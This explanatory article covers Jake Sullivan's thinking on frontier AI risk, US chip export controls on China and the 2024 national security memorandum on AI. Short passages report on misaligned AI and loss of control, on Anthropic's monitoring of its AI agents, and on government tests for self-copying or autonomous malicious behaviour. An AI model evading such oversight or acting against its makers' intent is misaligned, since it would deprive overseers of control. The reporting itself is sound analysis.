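# Jake Sullivan on frontier AI, national security and US–China AI risk

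## Sullivan's role and how he reasons about AI risk

Jake Sullivan is an American foreign-policy official and academic who served as National Security Adviser to President Joe Biden from January 2021 to January 2025. In that role he was involved in restricting sales of advanced computer chips to China, issuing the first US national security memorandum on artificial intelligence, and holding the first US government talks with China about the dangers of AI. Since leaving office he has written and spoken often about how the United States and China, which are competing to lead in AI, should handle a technology that could harm them both.

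Sullivan was born in Burlington, Vermont, and before 2021 had been a senior State Department official under Hillary Clinton and national security adviser to Biden as vice-president, according to his 2026 interview with The Wire China. A National Security Adviser has less power than the title suggests. The adviser brings the departments together to debate a policy and advises the president on the result, but commands no forces and does not write the rules on chip exports, which is the Commerce Department's job. Sullivan told the magazine that the Treasury had an important voice on technology controls and tariffs, though the president did not always side with it. He conceded that the deliberation on tariffs went on for years and changed rather little. The departments that drafted "his" policies and the president who approved them therefore share the credit or blame.

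He now teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, where he holds a professorship in statecraft named after Henry Kissinger. He is also a senior fellow at the University of New Hampshire's Carsey School, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Former National Security Advisors Examine America's Evolving National Security Strategy*. He hosts a podcast, The Long Game, with his former White House colleague Jon Finer.

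Four terms recur in his work on AI. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run them, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. *Export controls* are rules that require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

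### A planning assumption and four kinds of risk

Sullivan explained his approach at length in August 2025 in *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. When Labenz asked how soon he expected powerful AI, Sullivan said that government has to plan for the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a couple of years. He did not regard it as certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, however, because experts disagreed. Some very able people had told him it was close, while others had said that several things had to happen first and might take a long time. In office he had sought out these differing views by meeting the heads of the frontier labs as well as sceptical technologists, investors and academics.

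If transformative AI doesn't arrive by the end of 2028, a forecast that it would arrive by then will have been wrong, but using the possibility as a planning assumption may still have been sound. Preparing makes sense if the chance is large enough and being unprepared would do enough harm. Sullivan reasons the same way about regulation. He thinks officials should have standards and tools ready, and decide when to use them as it becomes clearer how the technology is developing.

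Sullivan sorts the risks into four "buckets", including security, economic and social risks. Security covers cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, and "wonder weapons" in the hands of a rival state. The economic risks are job losses and the concentration of wealth and power, and the social risks are misinformation and alienation. Each of these buckets also has opportunities, such as faster problem-solving on energy or a personal tutor for every child. For each item, Sullivan thinks government should act if it can take a step that would help, and otherwise leave the matter alone.

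He mostly set aside the fourth bucket, existential risk, calling its questions "too imponderable at the moment", and put his effort into the other three. He also admitted to having trouble with abstractions such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. His parting warning from the White House in January 2025 had a similar focus. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that he feared widespread access to lethal weapons, mass disruption of jobs, and an "avalanche of misinformation".

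Labenz objected that this order of work depends on how much time there is. He took seriously *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a leading developer sets off explosive growth in machine intelligence within two or three years. In his introduction to the episode, he said that the usual tools of policy and diplomacy are of little use in the most extreme cases, where leadership might also matter most.

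Sullivan replied that he had read the scenario, circulated it widely and called people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists said it was entirely credible and others less so. But he told Labenz that even if the world were heading that way, he would start with specific risks, because working through them would produce policy tools and a habit of detailed discussion between technologists and officials, both of which would also help in the extreme case.

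That answer holds better for some kinds of work than others. Officials who learn to test whether a model can help make bioweapons gain staff, access and techniques they could also use to test for loss of control. But better social insurance for displaced workers, another of his examples, would not help restrain a system its makers could not control. Sullivan's view of Congress also weakens his answer. A few minutes earlier, he had told Labenz that legislators tend to act on complex technology only after events force them to, as the September 11 attacks led to the Patriot Act. If so, much of the capacity he wants to build will come late, and may come too late on the *AI 2027* timetable.

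After the recording, Sullivan told Labenz that people who worry about AI safety should describe the worst scenarios as concretely as possible, so that those in power have a clear threat and a plan to consider. This fits his method, because a danger leaves the fourth bucket once someone has specified it closely enough for a government to act on it.

His later work gives that danger more attention. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) includes a powerful misaligned system among the threats the two governments should discuss, though he places it "further ahead" than terrorism, military accidents or a market crash. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) warns that competition without regard for risk could lead to loss of control. He also rejects the claim that safety work slows a country down, arguing that firms and officials hesitate to adopt systems they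 do not trust.

At a Harvard forum in October 2026 he went further. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) quotes him saying that "perhaps the most important race of them all" is to avoid a race to the bottom, in which each country skips safety measures to beat the other. In 2025 he had felt "less equipped" to answer the existential questions and preferred to approach them through easier ones. His priorities have changed since then, though his beliefs may be much the same, since he insisted in 2025 too that he took the extreme risks seriously, and a race to the bottom can cause ordinary accidents as well as catastrophe. His method can handle this version of the problem because two governments can negotiate over skipped precautions.

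### Eight possible worlds

In January 2026, Sullivan turned his habit of planning for several futures into a formal tool in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay. He wrote it with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who previously built AI systems in the US government. They argue that every confident AI policy rests on an unstated guess about the future, and they propose three questions to make these guesses explicit.

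The first concerns the technology. AI may advance to superintelligence, which they define as AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself recursively. Or it may turn out to be "bounded and jagged", meaning superb at mathematics or coding, weak at judgment or some physical tasks, and subject to limits that hold at least for a while.

Next they ask how easily a rival can catch up. Catching up is easy if spies can steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if developers can train well on older hardware, or if distillation works (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). It is hard if frontier capability depends on chips, data, talent and institutional know-how that a rival can't get by copying files.

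The third question is whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption because it expects to be able to imitate American advances later. Each of the three questions has two answers, so there are eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
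| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Alone at the frontier |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Facing all-out proliferation |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Ahead for a short time |
| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | In a long innovation race |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Comfortably ahead |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Competing to spread its systems abroad |
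| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Competing over deployment, as with 5G networks |

Sullivan and Feldman's advice on chip controls depends on the scenario. In World One, they would work with allies to tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" at every layer of the semiconductor supply chain, because even a narrow lead could be decisive and a rival short of compute can't quickly overcome the shortage.

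World Three differs from World One only in that copying is easy, and the case for controls depends on why copying is easy. If China has built a workable alternative to American chips, the controls are essentially useless and the contest shifts to deployment. If Chinese developers are catching up through theft, distillation or the spread of new algorithms, controls are less compelling but still buy time.

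World Seven also assumes no superintelligence. Gaining time matters less there because no short lead will be decisive, and refusing to sell may lose American firms foreign customers. The authors expect controls to bring less benefit and, in extreme cases, to damage the American position. They suggest that openly releasing or widely licensing safe versions of key systems may work better. An official who switched from World One's assumptions to World Seven's would therefore move from the tightest possible restriction to something close to promotion, even if nothing they knew about chips had changed.

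The prospects for a US–China agreement to restrain development differ less between World One and World Three. In World One, the authors think an agreement could plausibly help both countries build safety systems that keep pace. But they consider it fragile because neither side trusts the other, verification is difficult, and a country that cheated might gain an enduring lead. In World Three, enforcement is still hard, but they think a deal could be more viable because both governments would see the danger if terrorists and rogue states got superintelligence. Their premises also suggest a second reason, that a cheater's advantage would not last if others could soon copy it. This reason is weakened by their claim that arriving first could matter even more in World Three if progress keeps compounding.

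### Using the matrix, and where it strains

Sullivan and Feldman argue that an administration should choose a base case, the world it thinks most likely, and test each major policy against it. It should then ask what would prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, especially World One, even if it considers those worlds unlikely. Finally, it should hedge by identifying which policies work in several worlds, which it could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case proved wrong. The National Security Council would run these tests. Intelligence agencies would watch for movement along the three axes, such as faster copying or a shift in Chinese investment, and revise their estimates of how likely each world is.

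For chips, the reversibility test mostly favours restriction, because Washington can relax a licensing rule later but cannot recall chips that a Chinese laboratory has already installed, or model weights that anyone has downloaded. But restriction can also be hard to reverse, because a foreign customer who has built a data centre around Chinese equipment may not return to American suppliers.

The framework gives no probabilities and names no base case, so two officials can follow it faithfully and still disagree completely about chip sales, though they would know what they were disagreeing about. Sullivan's own base case has to be inferred. In *The Tech High Ground* he describes a contest with "no end date" and calls the image of a race to a finish line misleading, while defending tight chip controls and long-term industrial policy. That sounds most like World Five and unlike World One, where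 the first country across the finish line might stay ahead for good.

The authors acknowledge that yes-or-no answers are cruder than they would like, since China might invest partially in the frontier and catching up might be only somewhat hard. The format seems to fit the China question worst. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers there as racing along other lines of progress, so neither "racing" nor "not racing" describes them well. It attributes this partly to constraints on the industry and partly to Beijing's priorities.

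The axes also depend on one another. If an official puts even odds on each question and the answers are independent, every world has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China's choice to depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of AI and the difficulty of catching up. Suppose the official thinks China would race with 90% probability if superintelligence is attainable and 10% if it is not. The overall odds of a racing China are still even, but World One rises to 22.5% and World Two falls to 2.5%. Chip controls raise a related difficulty because, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge, they help determine whether catching up is hard. An official who uses the matrix to judge the controls is therefore taking as given something the controls are meant to change.

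The most serious gap is that no axis separates a superintelligence that people can control from one they cannot. Loss of control is the main reason for talking to Beijing in World One, but the advice to build superintelligence first assumes that the winner will be able to use it. If the system is dangerous whoever builds it, building it first gains nothing, and restraint becomes the main policy instead of a fragile supplement. Sullivan and Feldman propose adding a control axis if superintelligence comes within reach, replacing the one on whether AI levels off. This would keep the matrix at eight worlds, whereas splitting the four superintelligence worlds now would make twelve. It would also put off the question until there is less time to prepare for the answer, which is Labenz's complaint again.

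### Evidence on the first axis in 2026

Whether AI can take over the work of improving AI bears directly on the first question, and AI developers have begun to publish measurements. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development work. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the figure was under 1% in February. By August, the site reports, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did not operate with full autonomy in any of it.

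Anthropic reached these numbers by drawing about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and grouping them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a six-level scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. A Claude model may overrate how much Claude models contribute, but that bias would have to have grown much larger since February to explain a rise of that size.

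Estimates differ on how much AI speeds up research, which is a separate question from whether it can lead a task. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, and assuming the new code is as good as the old, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Colleagues at METR disagreed with him. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its research was significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. Both estimates could be right, since a researcher who produces twice as much may still have to wait for compute to run experiments.

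On this evidence, the superintelligence worlds deserve more weight than they did when the essay came out in January. A plateau is still possible, because leading a quarter of the work under supervision falls short of designing a successor alone. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track this kind of change, but they set no threshold at which superintelligence would count as "within reach" and its safety would enter the matrix.

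Some data on that question already exist. IT之家 reported that, alongside the automation estimate, Anthropic published figures on how it supervises its AI agents. One monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer.

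## Limiting China's access to advanced chips

Chip controls are the main way the United States has tried to make it hard for China to catch up in AI. Sullivan explained the thinking behind them in September 2022, less than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technological competition, he dropped what he called the "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

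Under a sliding scale, the limit on sales rises with the technology. When American firms bring out a new generation of chips, an older one becomes safe to export. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the limit stays fixed, so each new generation widens the gap between what American and Chinese developers can legally buy. The two policies are easy to confuse. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" as staying several generations ahead, which is closer to the sliding scale he was abandoning.

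### A small yard with a high fence

Sullivan described the policy as "small yard, high fence" in another set of *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), given on 12 October to introduce the National Security Strategy. The phrase means that government should tightly restrict a small number of technologies. He noted that universities and think tanks had used it for years, and said the government was now putting it into practice, having issued new chip rules the week before. He said the restrictions had to cover chokepoints in foundational technologies.

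The two ideas are compatible, since Washington can seek an unlimited lead in advanced chips and still trade freely in food or furniture. But restricting chips has effects beyond a small yard. In the September speech, Sullivan had called computing one of three "force multipliers" for the rest of technology, and holding a country back in computing also holds it back in many other fields. Seeking the largest possible lead also gives officials no point at which to stop tightening controls.

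In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (April 2023), Sullivan called the controls "tailored measures" and rejected Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade". He said the controls covered a narrow slice of technology and a small number of countries, and would stay focused on what could "tilt the military balance".

In October 2024, Sullivan described a test for new controls in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024). Officials would ask whether a technology was or would become foundational to national security, and whether the United States had a distinct advantage that rivals would struggle to overcome, or was itself behind and vulnerable to coercion. They would also ask whether rivals had ready substitutes and how broad a coalition would support the control. Advanced AI chips easily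 met this test in 2022 because China could not buy anything comparable elsewhere. As Chinese chips improve, the availability of substitutes becomes a reason to loosen the controls, but Sullivan did not say when that reason would outweigh the others.

### How the chip rules worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* in October 2022. The bureau justified it by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

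A chip needed a licence for sale to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length keeps the score from depending too much on which speed a manufacturer quotes.

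Nvidia's A100 was then a standard chip for training AI. Nvidia's datasheet lists 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. At 16 bits the speed halves to 312 trillion, so the score is the same. The A100's link to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore met both tests, and the bureau would presume that it should refuse a licence.

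Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing score but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. That was below the link-speed threshold, so Nvidia could sell the chip to China without this licence. The bureau had included link speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and a slow link leaves them idle. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's next chip, the H100, with a similarly reduced link speed.

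A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap by dropping the link test, so that a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a test of processing score per square millimetre, to stop sellers from getting round the limit by supplying several small chips instead of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits.

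| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed under 2022 test | Licence needed under 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The H20's fast memory made it better at running finished models than one would expect from its score. The bureau was measuring what mattered most for training, while developers needed more and more chips to run their models. The bureau also kept the limit at 4,800 as Nvidia's chips improved. The B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024, scores about 36,000, so the gap between the limit and the best chips grew without any new rule, as Sullivan had implied it should in his 2022 speech.

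### Tools, memory and the rest of the world

Refusing to sell China chips would not work for long if China could make its own, so the 2022 rule also covered machines for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. But the Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon, and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron are strong in other steps. Because the United States acted alone, its toolmakers risked losing sales to these foreign firms.

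Sullivan led talks with Dutch and Japanese officials in Washington in January 2023. Japan began requiring licenses to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands extended its controls to more lithography machines in September.

Allied support for the controls had limits. After Sullivan's October 2024 speech, a trade reporter asked what he would tell allies who were uneasy about the most aggressive controls (Brookings, 2024). Sullivan said he wasn't sure which controls the reporter meant. He thought allies broadly agreed on how to judge a control, though not on every result. That is a modest claim, because a government can accept his four questions and still decide that its toolmakers should keep their Chinese customers.

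Less than six weeks later, in December 2024, the Commerce Department restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on. It also restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and put 140 more companies on its trade blacklist. It extended American jurisdiction to some foreign-made tools but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office, went much further. Eighteen close allies could keep buying AI chips more or less freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries got a national allowance of 790 million points on the processing score for 2025 to 2027, enough for roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 points each. Approved data-centre operators could exceed that allowance. The administration wanted to stop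 chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's top AI adviser, complaining that it "restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world".

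### The case against the controls

Critics say the yard of restricted technologies kept growing. Much of the growth up to 2024 fixed weaknesses in the existing controls. Closing the A800 gap added no new technology to the yard, and fast memory is part of what makes an AI chip useful. The diffusion rule is harder to defend as a fix. Sullivan had said in 2023 that the controls did not target emerging economies, but the rule limited how many chips India, Brazil and even Poland, a NATO ally, could buy.

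In October 2024, Sullivan said of the "small yard" of restricted technologies that the government was "not looking to expand it needlessly." This rules out very little, because officials who expand a control think they need to. When a journalist from a Hong Kong news agency asked him that day whether the small yard was sustainable, he talked about planning for different paths the Chinese economy might take and did not say whether it was.

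Sullivan has a better reply to the claim that controls pushed China to build its own chips. In *The Tech High Ground* (*Foreign Affairs*, May/June 2026), he argues that Chinese leaders had made this a top priority and spent heavily on it before anyone in Washington contemplated the controls. The timing supports him, since Beijing released its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. But his reply addresses only the government's aims. Many Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and by taking these away Washington gave domestic chipmakers such as Huawei customers they might not otherwise have won.

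Some critics argue that the purpose of the chip controls shifted from denying China military technology to holding back its economy. In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (January 2026), Sullivan objected that American chips would let Tencent and Alibaba serve Chinese models to the rest of the world. That worry is at least partly commercial. Sullivan could answer that the same chip can train a chatbot or help design a missile, and the bureau argued in 2022 that China's merging of civilian and military research makes it hard to tell which use a buyer intends. This is a good reason to refuse civilian buyers in China, but it does not explain how a Chinese chatbot with customers in Africa would change the military balance.

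Three weeks before the 2022 rule, however, Sullivan was already seeking the largest possible lead and praising the controls on Russia as a way to "impose costs on adversaries". "Slid" may therefore be the wrong word, because the wider aim was there from the start, even though the administration justified the rule mainly by military uses and human rights.

The most alarming comparison for the chip controls is the American oil embargo of 1941. It left Japan to choose between giving up its conquests and seizing oil elsewhere before its stocks ran out, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor within five months. In 2023, Sullivan answered the charge of a "blockade" by pointing out that China could still buy most goods and that its trade with the United States had just set a record, which also answers part of this comparison. A developer without the best chips can still train smaller models, or train more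 slowly, whereas a navy cannot sail without oil. China has protested about the controls, including at the Geneva talks on AI, and has used its hold over rare earths in trade disputes, but it has not gone to war over them.

This reassurance weakens as AI becomes more important. If even a short lead could decide the contest, as in Sullivan and Feldman's World One, Beijing might see losing access to chips much as Tokyo saw losing oil. The more decisive Sullivan thinks the controls are, the less reason he has to expect China to tolerate them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, would be an obvious place for a conflict to start.

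### Sales under Trump and data centres in the Gulf

Sullivan expected the export controls to continue after he left office because Trump's first administration had pursued similar restrictions. In 2022 he organised a government exercise on how a US–China AI race might unfold. He told The Verge that all its scenarios assumed the controls would continue, and said, "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part."

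In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking a 25% cut. The H200's processing score is more than three times the threshold in the 2023 rule and nearly seven times the H20's score. Sullivan called the decision "just a gift to China". He believes China's main constraint is chips, not power, money or talent. He also objected to letting the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bring American equipment into its factories in China.

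Nvidia warned in 2022 that the controls would cost it a lot of money. Sullivan points out that the company was then worth less than $400 billion and was worth trillions three years later. This shows that Nvidia could thrive under the controls, although it may still have lost money because of them. He also predicts that selling to China will eventually hurt Nvidia, as he thinks it hurt Tesla, because Chinese firms learn from foreign companies and then displace them. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla built cars in China and worked with local suppliers, while Nvidia would be selling finished chips, which pass on less know-how.

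Sullivan's argument about DeepSeek is stronger. The company's cheap and capable R1 model led many people to conclude in January 2025 that the controls had failed. Sullivan says that DeepSeek's chief executive has repeatedly named chips as its main constraint. R1 also built on V3, which DeepSeek had trained on chips that the first rule allowed, so R1 was poor evidence about the tighter rule that followed.

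In January 2026 the Commerce Department turned Trump's decision into a rule. Officials would consider applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, and a seller could ship no more than half the volume there that it sold in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned. These terms may have changed since. The rule moved American policy back towards the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected in 2022, under which China could buy older chips than Americans could.

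The Trump administration also loosened policy on the Gulf states. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a vast AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi. The Biden administration had been willing to let American companies build in the Gulf, but on stricter conditions. Under the diffusion rule, an American cloud company with blanket approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of close allies. Sullivan had stated the aim in his October 2024 speech, saying that the infrastructure for training the next generation of models should be "built right here in the United States".

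That aim is in tension with another of his. In *The Tech High Ground*, he wants the government to finance American technology abroad so that the world's digital economy runs on it. Sacks wanted something close to this when he attacked the diffusion rule, but the two men differ over how much security to demand in return.

### What a six-month lead can show

At the Harvard forum in October 2026, Sullivan said the United States led at the frontier by about six months, largely because of its access to advanced chips. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that China produces only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre, often abroad, without importing them.

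If these figures are about right, roughly nine-tenths of China's effective supply comes from chips it did not make. The controls on chipmaking tools would then be working much better than the controls on the chips themselves, and catching smugglers and restricting remote access would probably slow Chinese developers more than extending the controls to another technology. However, the figures are rough. Counting chips ignores how powerful each one is, and Sullivan's explanation, as the newspaper reports it, does not mention chips that Nvidia sold to China legally.

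Other estimates of the gap are similar or smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) covers only hacking ability and compares models anyone can download with the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses broader benchmark scores and puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The choice of test may explain much of the difference. Neither estimate directly compares the two countries. The leading American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap at the frontier could be wider than three months.

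The size of the gap doesn't show how much the controls achieved, because nobody knows how far behind China would have been without them. Chinese labs might have caught up. Or American money and talent might have produced the same six-month lead anyway, with smuggling and distillation cancelling most of the controls' effect. Even a shrinking gap would not prove that the controls had failed, since it might have shrunk faster without them.

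The H200 sales could give better evidence. If Chinese developers speed up soon after large shipments arrive, and little else has changed, a lack of chips was probably holding them back, as Sullivan believes. If the gap with US developers stays the same, either something else is holding them back or they were already getting enough chips by other routes.

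## The 2024 national security memorandum on AI

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which addressed how to get American soldiers, analysts and diplomats to use American AI models. Chip controls may keep those models ahead of China's, but they don't get the government to use them. The memorandum stayed in force until President Trump replaced it in June 2026.

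In his October 2023 executive order on AI, Biden told Sullivan and the White House deputy chief of staff for policy to oversee the drafting of the memorandum and send him a text within 270 days, by late July 2024. Sullivan's staff worked on it with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments, and Biden signed it about three months after that deadline.

A national security memorandum binds federal agencies because the president runs the executive branch. By itself, it can't require companies to do anything, authorize spending that Congress hasn't approved, or give citizens the right to sue an agency for ignoring it. A later president can cancel it without Congress.

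### Three aims and who had to carry them out

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) aims to lead the world in developing safe AI, use AI for national security, and build international agreement on governing it.

| Aim | Order | Who was responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Look for ways to speed up visas for people working with sensitive technologies | National Security Adviser | 22 January 2025 |
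| Lead | Review intelligence priorities to improve detection of foreign threats to the AI and chip industries | National Security Council staff and Director of National Intelligence | 22 January 2025 |
| Lead | Develop classified tests of whether models help hackers | National Security Agency | 21 February 2025 |
| Lead | Seek to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | 21 February 2025 |
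| Lead | Identify weak points in the AI supply chain | Director of National Intelligence | 22 April 2025 |
| Lead | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
| Lead | Speed up permits for data centres, clean power and transmission lines | White House chief of staff's office | None |
| Use | Set up a working group on buying AI | Defense Department and Director of National Intelligence | 23 November 2024 |
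| Use | Form a group to coordinate AI policy | Chief AI officers of 11 agencies | 8 December 2024 |
| Use | Issue guidance on managing AI risks | Heads of departments | 22 April 2025 |
| Agree | Write a strategy for promoting international AI norms | State Department | 21 February 2025 |

The memorandum called attracting skilled foreigners a national security priority, but its visa order only required the national security adviser, then Sullivan, to hold a meeting to explore options. The deadline was two days after he left the post.

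To guard against espionage, Biden also directed the committee that reviews foreign investment to consider whether a deal would expose an American developer's training techniques. Sullivan wanted officials to give AI companies timely warnings about hackers and spies, as they already did for other industries.

The AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department, became the government's main contact for companies developing frontier AI. It was to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The last two tests come close to the existential questions that Sullivan later told Labenz were "too imponderable". Although nobody can test for an AI catastrophe itself, an evaluator can check whether a model can copy itself to another computer or write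 working attack software without help.

Testing was voluntary. If the institute found a serious danger, it would tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but the memorandum gave it no power to stop a release. When a reporter asked about making companies' commitments binding, White House officials said they were working with Congress and that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own conduct. In November 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published the results of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, which they had tested before Biden signed the memorandum. In December, they published the results of pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1.

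### What agencies could and could not do with AI

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the rules for that conduct. It listed nine prohibited uses. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status.

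Some of the prohibitions were narrower than they sound. One banned using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech, which was already illegal. Another still allowed AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if the system had passed rigorous tests and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

The nuclear rule barred agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to "remove a human 'in the loop'" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision "to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment". As well as the choice to fire, a person would also need to be in the loop when a system assessed a missile warning for the president or passed on the launch order. The rule did not ban AI from either task, and it did not specify how much that person had to understand or check.

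A second category, high-impact uses, was permitted with safeguards. It included identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and deploying malicious software that could rewrite itself without human oversight. Before using AI in these ways, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and provide for human oversight. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to proceed.

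An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the officer determined in writing that the safeguard would increase certain risks, seriously damage national security or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to notify the National Security Adviser within three days. Waivers did not apply to the prohibited uses.

Civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that this left national security agencies to police themselves. The text supports their objection, because an agency's chief AI officer was responsible for promoting AI there but could also carry out the "independent" review of a system and waive the requirement for one. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments had to publish how many waivers they granted each year, but not what the waivers allowed.

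In partial response, officials said most of the memorandum was public and its classified annex dealt mainly with adversaries. They also expected to keep updating the framework and had lawyers working on new legal problems as they arose. None of this let an outsider check a particular system.

Timing was another weakness, because only the deadlines for the procurement working group and the coordination group fell before Biden left office. Agencies did not have to begin applying the framework's safeguards until April 2025. Sullivan said he had strong signals of support from both parties in Congress for funding the work, but a new president could drop it without Congress's permission.

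### The best team, left off the field

Sullivan presented the memorandum at the National Defense University in Washington on the day Biden signed it. He argued that AI differed from earlier technologies in three ways. First, it was developing faster. Researchers had worked out about 150,000 protein structures by 2018, and four years later Google DeepMind released predictions for hundreds of millions. Second, its course was unusually uncertain, so government had to prepare both for progress to level off and for it to accelerate sharply. Third, private companies were leading its development, whereas government had played an early and critical role in nuclear physics, space flight and the internet.

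He concluded from this that having the best models was not enough. If competitors put AI to use faster, the United States could have the best team and "lose because we didn't put it on the field". In the speech he also previewed the AI diffusion rule and defended the first talks with China in Geneva.

For example, suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese developers, but American agencies need a year to approve a new model while the Chinese military needs three months. American forces would be using models 12 months behind the frontier, while Chinese forces would be using models only nine months behind it, despite the American lead in development. With a lead that short, faster approval could help as much as a large advance in the technology.

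Sullivan claimed that safeguards would speed up the adoption of AI. "Uncertainty breeds caution", he said, so officials who doubt that a system is safe will be slow to use it. He cited the early railways as a precedent, because safety standards had allowed trains to run faster.

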